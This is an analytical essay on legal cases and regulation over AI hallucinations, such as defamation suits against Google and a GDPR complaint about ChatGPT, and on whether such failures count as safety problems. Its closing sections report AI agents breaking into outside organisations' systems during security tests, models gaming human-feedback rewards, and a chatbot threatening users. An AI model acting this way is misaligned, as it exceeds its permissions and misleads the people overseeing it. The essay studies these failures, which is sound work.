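Starbuck's case against Google raises the question of whether the company had notice of its AI tools' errors. He posted complaints on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that the tools produced from 14 August onwards, including claims of sexual assault and a criminal record. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

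In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to dismiss the suit. Under Delaware's rules, Starbuck needed only to describe facts that could possibly entitle him to win. Adams found it possible that the letters had identified the same falsehoods, and that the people responsible at Google had seen the letters and done nothing. Google relied on *Walters* and its own disclaimers, but Adams had no record of which users had seen which warnings, and left the matter until after the parties exchange evidence. She also noted that Delaware law does not require a reader to have believed the statement.

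Starbuck says a Google chatbot generated an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and Adams's opinion accepted, for now, that this might be right. But a language model has no record of other people's conversations unless its developer connects it to one. The figure may well be another hallucination, despite its precision, and Starbuck will need Google's logs to show otherwise.

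The ruling does not decide whether an AI company can defame someone, because Google conceded, for this motion only, that it can. None of Google's three arguments relied on Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), in which Volokh and his fellow law professor Jane Bambauer discuss the case, takes the position that Section 230 does not protect text that a company's own AI generates. That seems the natural reading, but it remains untested in this case.

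Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a claim without either of the weaknesses in Walters's. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts. Former customers told them that, according to Google, the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices (The Star, *Who pays when AI is wrong?*, 2025). No such lawsuit existed. Executives found the falsehoods in Google's AI Overviews and tried to correct them through Google's tools, without success.

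The complaint alleges that Google cited several sources, none of which contained the claim. It also describes a customer who ended a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the chief executive explained that the story was false. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears to be a private figure and to have evidence of lost business.

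So far the courts have ruled only on where to hear Wolf River's defamation case against Google. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at 24.7 million dollars in a letter that Google received with the complaint on 14 March 2025. Google had 30 days from then to move the case to federal court but took 87 days. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to the Minnesota state court. There are no reports yet of a judge deciding whether Google's AI overviews were defamatory, whether Google was at fault, or how much of the lost business the overviews caused.

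James Keene, whose work as an undercover prison informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, says that Google's AI overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. A federal judge in Illinois let part of his defamation suit proceed in September 2026. On 14 October he filed an amended complaint alleging that false statements continued into late September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). One overview placed him in a prison in Butner, North Carolina. That description fits Larry Hall, the prisoner Keene was sent to befriend, so the software may have merged the two men. The allegations remain unproven.

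In Canada, the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google for 1.5 million dollars. The Daily Beast's *Fiddler Sues Google After A.I. Wrongly Calls Him a Sex Offender* reports that a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert after residents saw a Google AI overview that wrongly called him a convicted sex offender. If the account is accurate, readers believed the overview.

In some of the newest American suits, plaintiffs allege that AI tools distorted facts rather than inventing them. Sergii Grybniak, whom the US securities regulator had accused of fraud, complains that AI tools described him as legally responsible for it. As far as Volokh can tell, a court had found only that he failed to register an offering, and he settled the other claims without admitting anything. This type of error is a failure of faithfulness to a source. Courts are familiar with similar disputes over newspapers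 that overstate what a document contains, so judges can decide these cases without a theory of hallucination.

### Google's own statement, according to Munich

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich went further than any of these American rulings by holding Google directly liable for AI Overviews that falsely accused publishing companies of running subscription scams. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the court's theory of liability new, though the false claim itself was ordinary.

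Search engines usually have some protection because they point to pages that other people wrote. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the judges treated the overview as Google's own statement because it drew material from several sites, arranged it under headings that no single source contained and gave its own answer. A search on 10 February, after the companies had sent Google a formal legal warning, still produced much the same accusations.

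Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this, Connor reported for Deutsche Welle, because the overview made sense on its own and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. Each breach of the injunction can cost Google up to 250,000 euros, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google said it would appeal. The injunction is interim and awards no damages, and under the court's reasoning Google could still argue that a more prominent warning would have changed the result.

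### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's record

A false answer can break data protection law even if only the person it describes reads it. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence, according to BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children* also describes how the answer mixed these false claims with true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children.

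In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. The GDPR, which Norway also applies, requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Noyb argues that a company can't meet that duty by adding a small note that its statements may be untrue. It wants the authority to fine OpenAI and make it remove the false output. Fines can reach 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* notes. Published accounts of the complaint mention no decision.

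The authority would have to decide what "accurate" means for a system with no file on Holmen. A language model may produce the murder story in one conversation and not in the next, and no single parameter contains it, so the story can't be corrected like a wrong address in a bank's records. ChatGPT can now search the web for people's names, which makes the story less likely to recur, but noyb argues that the false data may still be inside the model. In an earlier noyb complaint, about a public figure's date of birth, OpenAI had said it could block such data from appearing but could not correct it.

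### One severe hallucination in 100,000

A company can also be investigated over the error rate it advertises. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas firm, sold hospitals a product that summarises patients' condition and treatment for doctors and nurses. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 per cent, or under one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated it under the state's law against deceptive trade practices and alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

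The parties settled in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed that if it advertises such measures, it will either disclose what they mean and how it calculated them or have an independent auditor support the claim. It must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

Even an honest company would struggle to prove that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries. To be 95 per cent confident, it would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. An automatic grader would be faster, but even with a low false-alarm rate, the false alarms would far outnumber the real errors and make them hard to find.

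Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided what the true rate was or when an error counts as severe. Texas needed no special AI law to require that the measure be defined. This requirement is easy to impose and would improve most advertising about hallucination.

### Rules written in advance

Lawsuits come after the harm. Regulators have also tried to set standards in advance, but few of these bind developers of ordinary chatbots.

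The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to the risks of generative AI in July 2024, as a companion to its framework for managing AI risk. The guide lists *confabulation* among twelve risks and defines it as confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. The definition also includes answers that depart from the prompt or contradict the model's earlier statements, so it covers some of the instability that other definitions of hallucination leave out. NIST advises developers to verify the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release, and not to generalise from narrow or anecdotal tests. The guide is voluntary, but a court could still use it as evidence of what a careful company does, the sort of argument about standards that worries Goldman.

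Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding but applies only to high-risk AI systems. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy levels and metrics in its instructions, and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. The Act sets no percentage for accuracy and leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

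These duties were due to begin in August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A general chatbot or search summary is not high-risk just because it can be wrong. Article 15 would probably not have covered Air Canada's chatbot, ChatGPT's answer about Holmen or Google's overviews, even if it had been in force. A tool like Pieces's might qualify as high-risk if it counted as a medical device.

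A separate EU directive on defective products may matter more to injured people. It treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. In Europe, this should settle whether ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI and the bereaved families are disputing in California, where the company calls it a service. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not harm to reputation or a refused refund.

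Attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to 13 AI companies in December 2025, warning that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might already violate state law. They asked the companies to test models for such outputs before release, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and let outsiders evaluate models and publish the results without needing permission. They also asked the companies to notify users who had received potentially harmful answers, much as firms do after a data breach.

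The officials did not need to prove anything to send the letter, which is not a legal judgment. But notifying users, as it requests, would close a gap that no incident database can, because companies would work from their own logs. This would be hard to carry out. A company can list the customers whose passwords leaked, but it would need software to identify which of billions of answers were delusional.

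### When a disclaimer should count

Companies have answered many of these complaints by saying that they told users to check. This argument is strongest in cases like *Walters*, where the journalist had the real legal complaint, saw warnings and did not believe the summary. A developer can't verify every possible answer in advance, and it is reasonable to expect a professional who has the source to read it.

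Air Canada, by contrast, wrote the refund policy that its chatbot was there to explain. If 10,000 customers each spent five minutes checking the chatbot's answer, they would lose more than 800 hours in total, while one employee could have checked and corrected it in an afternoon. When a company gives information about its own prices, rules or accounts, it should bear the cost of a wrong answer, regardless of the small print. Air Canada was rightly held liable even though its chatbot had linked to the correct page.

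Third parties such as MacIsaac and Wolf River never agreed to accept the risk of an error, and a warning to Google's users protects them only if it stops those users from believing what they read. In the trial with medical students, a standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far they followed its advice. A court should therefore examine evidence of what the particular reader saw and believed before it treats a disclaimer as a complete answer to a claim. The Georgia court was able to do this, but the Delaware court could not yet.

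A disclaimer has even less force once the company knows about a specific falsehood. "AI can make mistakes" warns of errors in general, but after Starbuck's letters Google may have had a list of specific ones. Developers can fairly reply that they have no simple way to delete one false association from a model. They can filter names, however, and OpenAI has evidently done so. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever it was about to write "Brian Hood", the name of an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been to prison for bribery. The filter blocked the false claim, but it also blocked any true sentence that named him or anyone else called Brian Hood.

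## Whether these failures are safety problems

A court can make an airline pay for its chatbot's mistake without deciding whether the mistake was a safety problem. Developers, governments and research funders can't avoid that question, because they have limited money and staff for AI safety. Some of them want to spend most of it on future systems that might escape human control or help someone build a weapon. The argument for giving today's failures a larger share has four premises and a conclusion:

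1. Deployed models give false answers, or break their developers' rules, often enough to matter.
2. People rely on the models.
3. Some of the resulting harm is serious.
4. Users and markets do not correct the errors in time.
5. These failures are therefore a safety problem now, and they deserve priority.

The conclusion combines two claims, that these failures are a safety problem and that they deserve priority. If the premises are true, the first claim holds on most definitions of "safety problem". The second also depends on whether time or money spent on these failures prevents more harm than it would elsewhere, which the premises don't cover.

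### Fewer errors, more use

A sceptic can accept every published test result and still argue that errors are too rare to matter. Many tests use deliberately hard questions, and the best models now get far fewer of them wrong than they did a year ago. Hallucinations have generally become less likely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts worked on. People also make mistakes, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2025 that models probably hallucinate less than people do, though in more surprising ways.

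But the number of errors can rise even when the error rate falls. Bengio and colleagues report that companies have deployed AI systems much more widely because the systems have become more reliable. If the error rate halves while use triples, the number of wrong answers rises by half.

Users may also check a better tool less carefully. Suppose a tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users catch nine errors in ten, so that 1 per cent of its answers are wrong and go unnoticed. The developer then cuts the error rate to 2 per cent, but users have got used to good answers and catch only four errors in ten. The share of answers that are wrong and unnoticed is now

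0.02 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.012

or 1.2 per cent, slightly more than before. These figures are invented, but Bengio and colleagues describe early evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny.

A doctor with a wrong belief about a drug misleads only their own patients, but a model can repeat the error to everyone who asks. A developer who finds the error may, however, be able to correct it for everyone at once. Nobody has published an error rate for ordinary use across all the leading products, so the premise rests on difficult tests, known failures and the large number of users.

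### People use what they say they distrust

Polling gives some reason to doubt that people rely on chatbots. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, 27 per cent of Americans said they hardly ever trusted AI-generated information, 49 per cent said they trusted it only some of the time, and 21 per cent said they trusted it most or almost all of the time (AI Directory, 2026). If people discount what a chatbot tells them, its errors may do little harm.

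Yet 51 per cent in the same poll used AI for research. For *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and found that 49 per cent used chatbots. The table shows the survey questions most relevant to false information and reliance.

| Who answered | Question | Answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who do not use chatbots | How far this is "a reason why you do not use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots": "I don't trust them to give accurate information" | Major reason 45, minor reason 30, not a reason 23 |
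| Chatbot users | Whether using chatbots "helps or hurts" this: "How informed you are" | Helps 58, neither 32, hurts 10 |
| Chatbot users | Whether they "ever use" chatbots for this: "To get medical advice" | Yes 42, no 58 |
| All adults | Whether they "ever read" AI summaries "at the top of a search engine result" | Yes 60, no 30, not sure 10 |

Non-users cited lack of interest (60 per cent) and concern about personal information (54 per cent) as major reasons more often than inaccuracy. The medical figure amounts to 20 per cent of all adults. Because 60 per cent of adults read AI summaries and only 49 per cent use chatbots, at least 11 per cent read the summaries without using a chatbot, so avoiding chatbots out of distrust does not keep people away from AI answers.

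None of these questions measures how worried people are about false answers. In a CNN poll from June 2026, reported by Good Morning America, 69 per cent of Americans trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all", but that question does not measure this worry either, because it is about the companies rather than the accuracy of their products.

The polls show that people use chatbots widely but generally distrust them. Trusting a chatbot "some of the time" is sensible, since it is right some of the time, but this protects people only if they can tell when it is right. In experiments, both patients and physicians often could not. The experiments show that some distrustful users will still act on a wrong answer.

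### A film date, a drug dose and a person in crisis

Most wrong answers are harmless, and in the worst cases that have reached the courts, the parties still dispute the chatbots' role. A critic can therefore argue that these failures are ordinary quality defects and that calling them safety problems is alarmist.

Engineers already distinguish defects from hazards. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which guides the writers of international safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. A wrong answer becomes a hazard when there is a realistic path from it to harm. The expected harm from one answer is roughly

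e × a × (1 − k) × h

where e is the chance that the answer is wrong, a is the chance that someone acts on a wrong answer, k is the chance that somebody catches the error before it does damage, and h is the size of the damage.

If a chatbot dates a film to 1995 when it came out in 1994, a user may lose a quiz. The harm per error, h, is close to zero, so even a high error rate is only a quality problem. The same mistake could cost money in a dispute over when the film's copyright expires, so whether an error is a safety problem depends on how the answer is used as well as on what it says.

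A wrong dose is different because the harm, h, is large. The setting also matters, because a hospital pharmacist may notice that a dose is ten times too high, but a parent giving medicine at home may have nobody to ask. Suppose a quiz tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time and a dosing tool 0.1 per cent of the time. If a wrong dose does 10,000 times as much harm as a wrong film date, and the other factors are equal, the dosing tool, though more accurate, does 100 times as much expected harm per answer as the quiz tool.

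An answer to a person in crisis may be dangerous even if everything in it is true. Accurate information about a method of suicide can cause a death, and so can a reply that agrees with someone's despair. A developer who measures only factual accuracy will miss this hazard. Harmful replies may also be least likely to be corrected in time here, because the only reader is the person at risk, who may be in no state to judge them.

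Guide 51 defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Under that definition, a false criminal accusation or a refused refund is a wrong but not a safety failure. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) favour a wider definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm that AI systems cause. They object to treating the field as the study of catastrophes from future systems or as a branch of safety engineering.

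Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition makes it easy to call today's failures safety problems, since it covers libel as well as poisoning. It also makes the label less informative, because if the field includes every harm, belonging to it doesn't show which problems matter most. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept this and want people to judge each project on its merits. The wrong dose and the answer in a crisis qualify under either definition, and the premise is only that *some* of the harm is serious.

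### Whether anyone corrects the errors in time

Companies lose customers when their products fail, so they might fix dangerous errors without attention from safety researchers or regulators. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense. They expect market forces to give companies enough incentive in many cases, and regulation to fill the gaps.

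Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a cautious safety culture, has the best safety record of the four companies they compare. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively and lost its licence, which they think was a big part of why it fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. The flattering GPT-4o update also fits the theory, because users noticed the problem and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

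Narayanan and Kapoor also say this mechanism can fail, because buyers often can't judge how safe a product is and companies can leave other people to suffer the consequences of poor safety. After a car crash, investigators can usually trace a product failure, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. With social media, even researchers disagree about which harms the recommendation algorithms cause, and Narayanan and Kapoor say market forces were arguably insufficient. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

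A coding tool is closer to transport, because the program crashes when the code is wrong and the customer knows which tool wrote it. Private medical or legal advice is closer to social media, because the user may never learn that the answer was wrong, the damage may appear months later, and only the user and the company can see the conversation.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in testing. Such failures make hospitals careful about new tools. But patients can use a chatbot without a hospital's approval, and by February 2026 a fifth of American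 adults used one for medical advice.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on who is most exposed to AI risks and who is most responsible for addressing them. The experts judged users and the public most vulnerable, and assigned most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch misaligns incentives. Lawsuits can make companies pay for some of the harm, but usually years after it happens. The premise is therefore strongest for hidden errors that harm the public, and weakest for products that professional buyers test first.

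### Who thinks what should come first

People who agree that today's failures do harm still disagree about how important they are. Much of the argument dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, the researchers who wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an influential 2021 paper about the risks of large language models, published a reply.

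In their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Distributed AI Research Institute [DAIR], 2023), they wrote that the harms are "real and present" and "follow from the acts of people and corporations". They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

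This position prioritises present harms, but hallucination isn't the main one. The statement recommends that regulators focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. A developer could halve its model's error rate without addressing any of these.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar ranking by a different argument. They treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which can transform society but remains under human control. If they are right, inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of trust matter far more than catastrophic scenarios. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that "normal" was not meant to trivialise adapting to AI. Their preferred policy is resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb unexpected harm. They concede in the guide that they should have said more clearly that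 this policy also applies to diffuse risks. Widespread small errors in medical or legal answers would be one such risk.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, sees unreliability as a limit of systems that learn statistical patterns without an explicit model of the world. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that such systems work best when the stakes are low and rough results are good enough, and that developers should combine them with systems that manipulate symbols and rules. A year later, in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he wrote that in the near term he worried less about superintelligent machines than about mediocre, unreliable AI that is widely deployed and has access to the outside world.

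Marcus's second essay has aged better than his first. The best models now answer many more hard questions correctly, which is difficult to reconcile with the first essay's claim of a wall. However, developers have also added tools and retrieval, which Marcus could count as moves toward the approach he advocates. The second essay's concern about giving models access to the world anticipated the problems with agents, and it can still apply as models improve.

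Others think the problem is shrinking and that the benefits outweigh what remains. They can cite the falling error rates, the dermatology experiment in which an AI assistant corrected nearly five times as many decisions as it spoiled, and the Pew users who said chatbots made them better informed. The Pew answers are weak evidence because a misinformed person can feel well informed. A stronger argument is that people lose something when a company withholds a useful tool, especially if they have no doctor or lawyer to ask. But a product can be worth having overall and still contain a hazard that its maker could remove.

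The case for putting catastrophe first starts from how much could be lost. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that called for a worldwide effort to reduce the danger of AI causing human extinction, and ranked that danger with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). *Big bang, low bar* defends such concern against a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. Its central principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

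A one in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, far more than anyone attributes to chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating such a probability as if someone had measured it. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That number reflected their uncertainty, which further observation resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of catastrophic misalignment also reflect uncertainty, and that the true risk may be zero. But the astronomers were right to keep watching the asteroid while they were uncertain, and Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a main goal.

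The two sides also disagree about remedies. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, stresses that it is urgent to govern superintelligent AI and make progress on *alignment*, which means getting systems to act as people intend. Some people who share that concern want to restrict who can build or obtain the most powerful models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls this approach brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

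### How the international review treats reliability

Bengio and colleagues put reliability and loss of control in the same chapter, on risks from malfunctions. When they narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI, they dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage but kept reliability. They list hallucinations, basic reasoning errors, failures on unfamiliar inputs, failures in using tools, and breakdowns between agents that work together. They conclude that no combination of methods yet gives the high reliability that critical fields need.

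Their evidence of harm varies in quality. They cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions, but that rate depends on which questions were asked. They also list the fare rule invented by Air Canada's chatbot as a hallucination by a general-purpose system, although the chatbot may not have used a language model.

Bengio and colleagues define *loss of control* as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish this from today's unintended behaviour because AI systems would need much greater capabilities and would have to use them to undermine oversight. They do not rank the two risks or recommend policies.

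Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025 and saw one another's reasons between rounds. If organisations and governments add no new safeguards, the experts expect false information to be among the five most severe risks over the next five years, together with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentrated power. Assuming practical safeguards were in place, they still gave five risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, but false information was not one of them.

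This is useful evidence about what to prioritize, because it suggests that ordinary measures might do more against false information than against, say, AI-assisted weapons. But it is only expert opinion. Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts may have imagined different routes to catastrophe, and the ranking covers false information from AI generally, not just chatbots' mistakes.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

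Critics of the 2023 statements feared that talk of extinction would distract from harm already happening. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning in disputes about AI risk, attributes a version of this claim to four speakers.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

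In the first experiment, reading about existential risks raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. It also raised their rating for immediate risks by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered it. In the third and largest experiment, the effect on existential risks was similar, at 0.25 points, but the effect on immediate risks was smaller and could have been due to chance.

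In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment. There, people in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

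The experiments are evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks, but they don't settle whether institutions must choose between them. A person can rate both risks higher, but a ministry that hires ten people to study weapons can't have the same ten audit medical chatbots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

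A shift in institutions' priorities would not by itself show that talk of existential risk caused it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of existential risk increased hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear. The best evidence would be budgets, staff numbers and legislative time before and after 2023, compared with the same figures for fields where nobody warned of extinction.

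### The claim of common roots

If the same weaknesses cause both current errors and future disasters, developers don't entirely have to choose which to address. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes a social version of this idea, in which present harms magnify other dangers. For example, a public that can't agree on basic facts might respond badly to a pandemic. The technical version is that models are poor at detecting their own limits and apply learned rules unreliably, and that both weaknesses matter more when a model acts on its own.

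If a chatbot can't distinguish guesses from knowledge, a reader may still catch its wrong answers, but an agent with the same weakness may act on a guess before anyone sees it. Rabanser and colleagues emphasise that an agent should recognise when to abstain or pass a decision to a person. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 50 of them wrong, and a supervisor has time to review 100. If the agent flags the 100 actions it is least sure of, and these include 40 of the wrong ones, a supervisor who catches all 40 leaves 10 errors. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 100 reviewed actions will include about 5 errors, and about 45 will get through.

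Weak generalisation has a similar pattern. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned a rule that worked in training but failed elsewhere, and brittle refusals plausibly have the same cause.

Poorly chosen rewards produce both kinds of failure too. Scoring by accuracy alone encourages a model to guess. In another experiment Bengio and colleagues cite, human feedback made models better at convincing people their answers were right, but the answers were not right more often. More capable systems seem more likely to find and exploit such flaws in their rewards.

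The categories can be hard to separate. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened users in some conversations. Rabanser and colleagues classify its behaviour as a failure of consistency and note that Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. Narayanan and Kapoor blame inadequate testing, since the developers evidently did not expect long conversations. Bengio and colleagues use a threatening message from an early chatbot as an example of misalignment, and say it is unclear whether such behaviour foreshadows anything worse.

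The claim of common roots has limits. Training models to confess to rule-breaking did not make them report hallucinations, as Yona and colleagues note, so the two kinds of self-knowledge may be separate abilities. Capability also affects the two dangers differently. A more capable model usually makes fewer factual errors, but an agent that pursues the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it gets better at long tasks. Bengio and colleagues listed agents' tendency to fail on long tasks as one reason loss of control was not yet feasible. Making agents more dependable could therefore remove a barrier to loss of control unless developers also make the agents' goals and limits more secure.

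### Agents that exceed their authority

That concern became less abstract in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. These incidents came to light after Bengio and colleagues had gathered their evidence, which dates from before December 2025. They fall well short of the group's definition of loss of control, because the companies regained control, but they do show agents exceeding their authority outside a simulation.

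The incidents also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system must be shown to work in minor roles before anyone trusts it with consequential ones, because these agents reached real systems while their developers were still testing them. Other parts of the essay are more convincing, including its advice to give a system only the access it needs, make its actions reversible and stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit. Those measures would help against both a confused agent and one that pursues the wrong goal.

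Such cases may differ in kind from hallucination. A hallucination is a false statement, which a reader can check against the facts. An agent that breaks into a computer may have described every step accurately. The fault lies in what it did and whether it had permission. Because the intrusion depends on the agent's skill, a more accurate model with the same aims could do more damage.

The difference is smaller if the agent misunderstood its situation. An agent that attacks a real company because it mistakes the company's server for part of the exercise has made a factual error with large consequences. If it knows the server is real and off limits, but attacks because success earns a reward, better factual knowledge won't stop it. Investigators could distinguish these explanations by rerunning the task in a sealed copy of the network and changing only what the agent is told about the target.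 If clearly telling the agent that the server belongs to an outsider stops the attacks, the developer should improve how agents learn and check the boundaries of a task. If the attacks continue, the developer has to change the rewards and restrict the agent's access.
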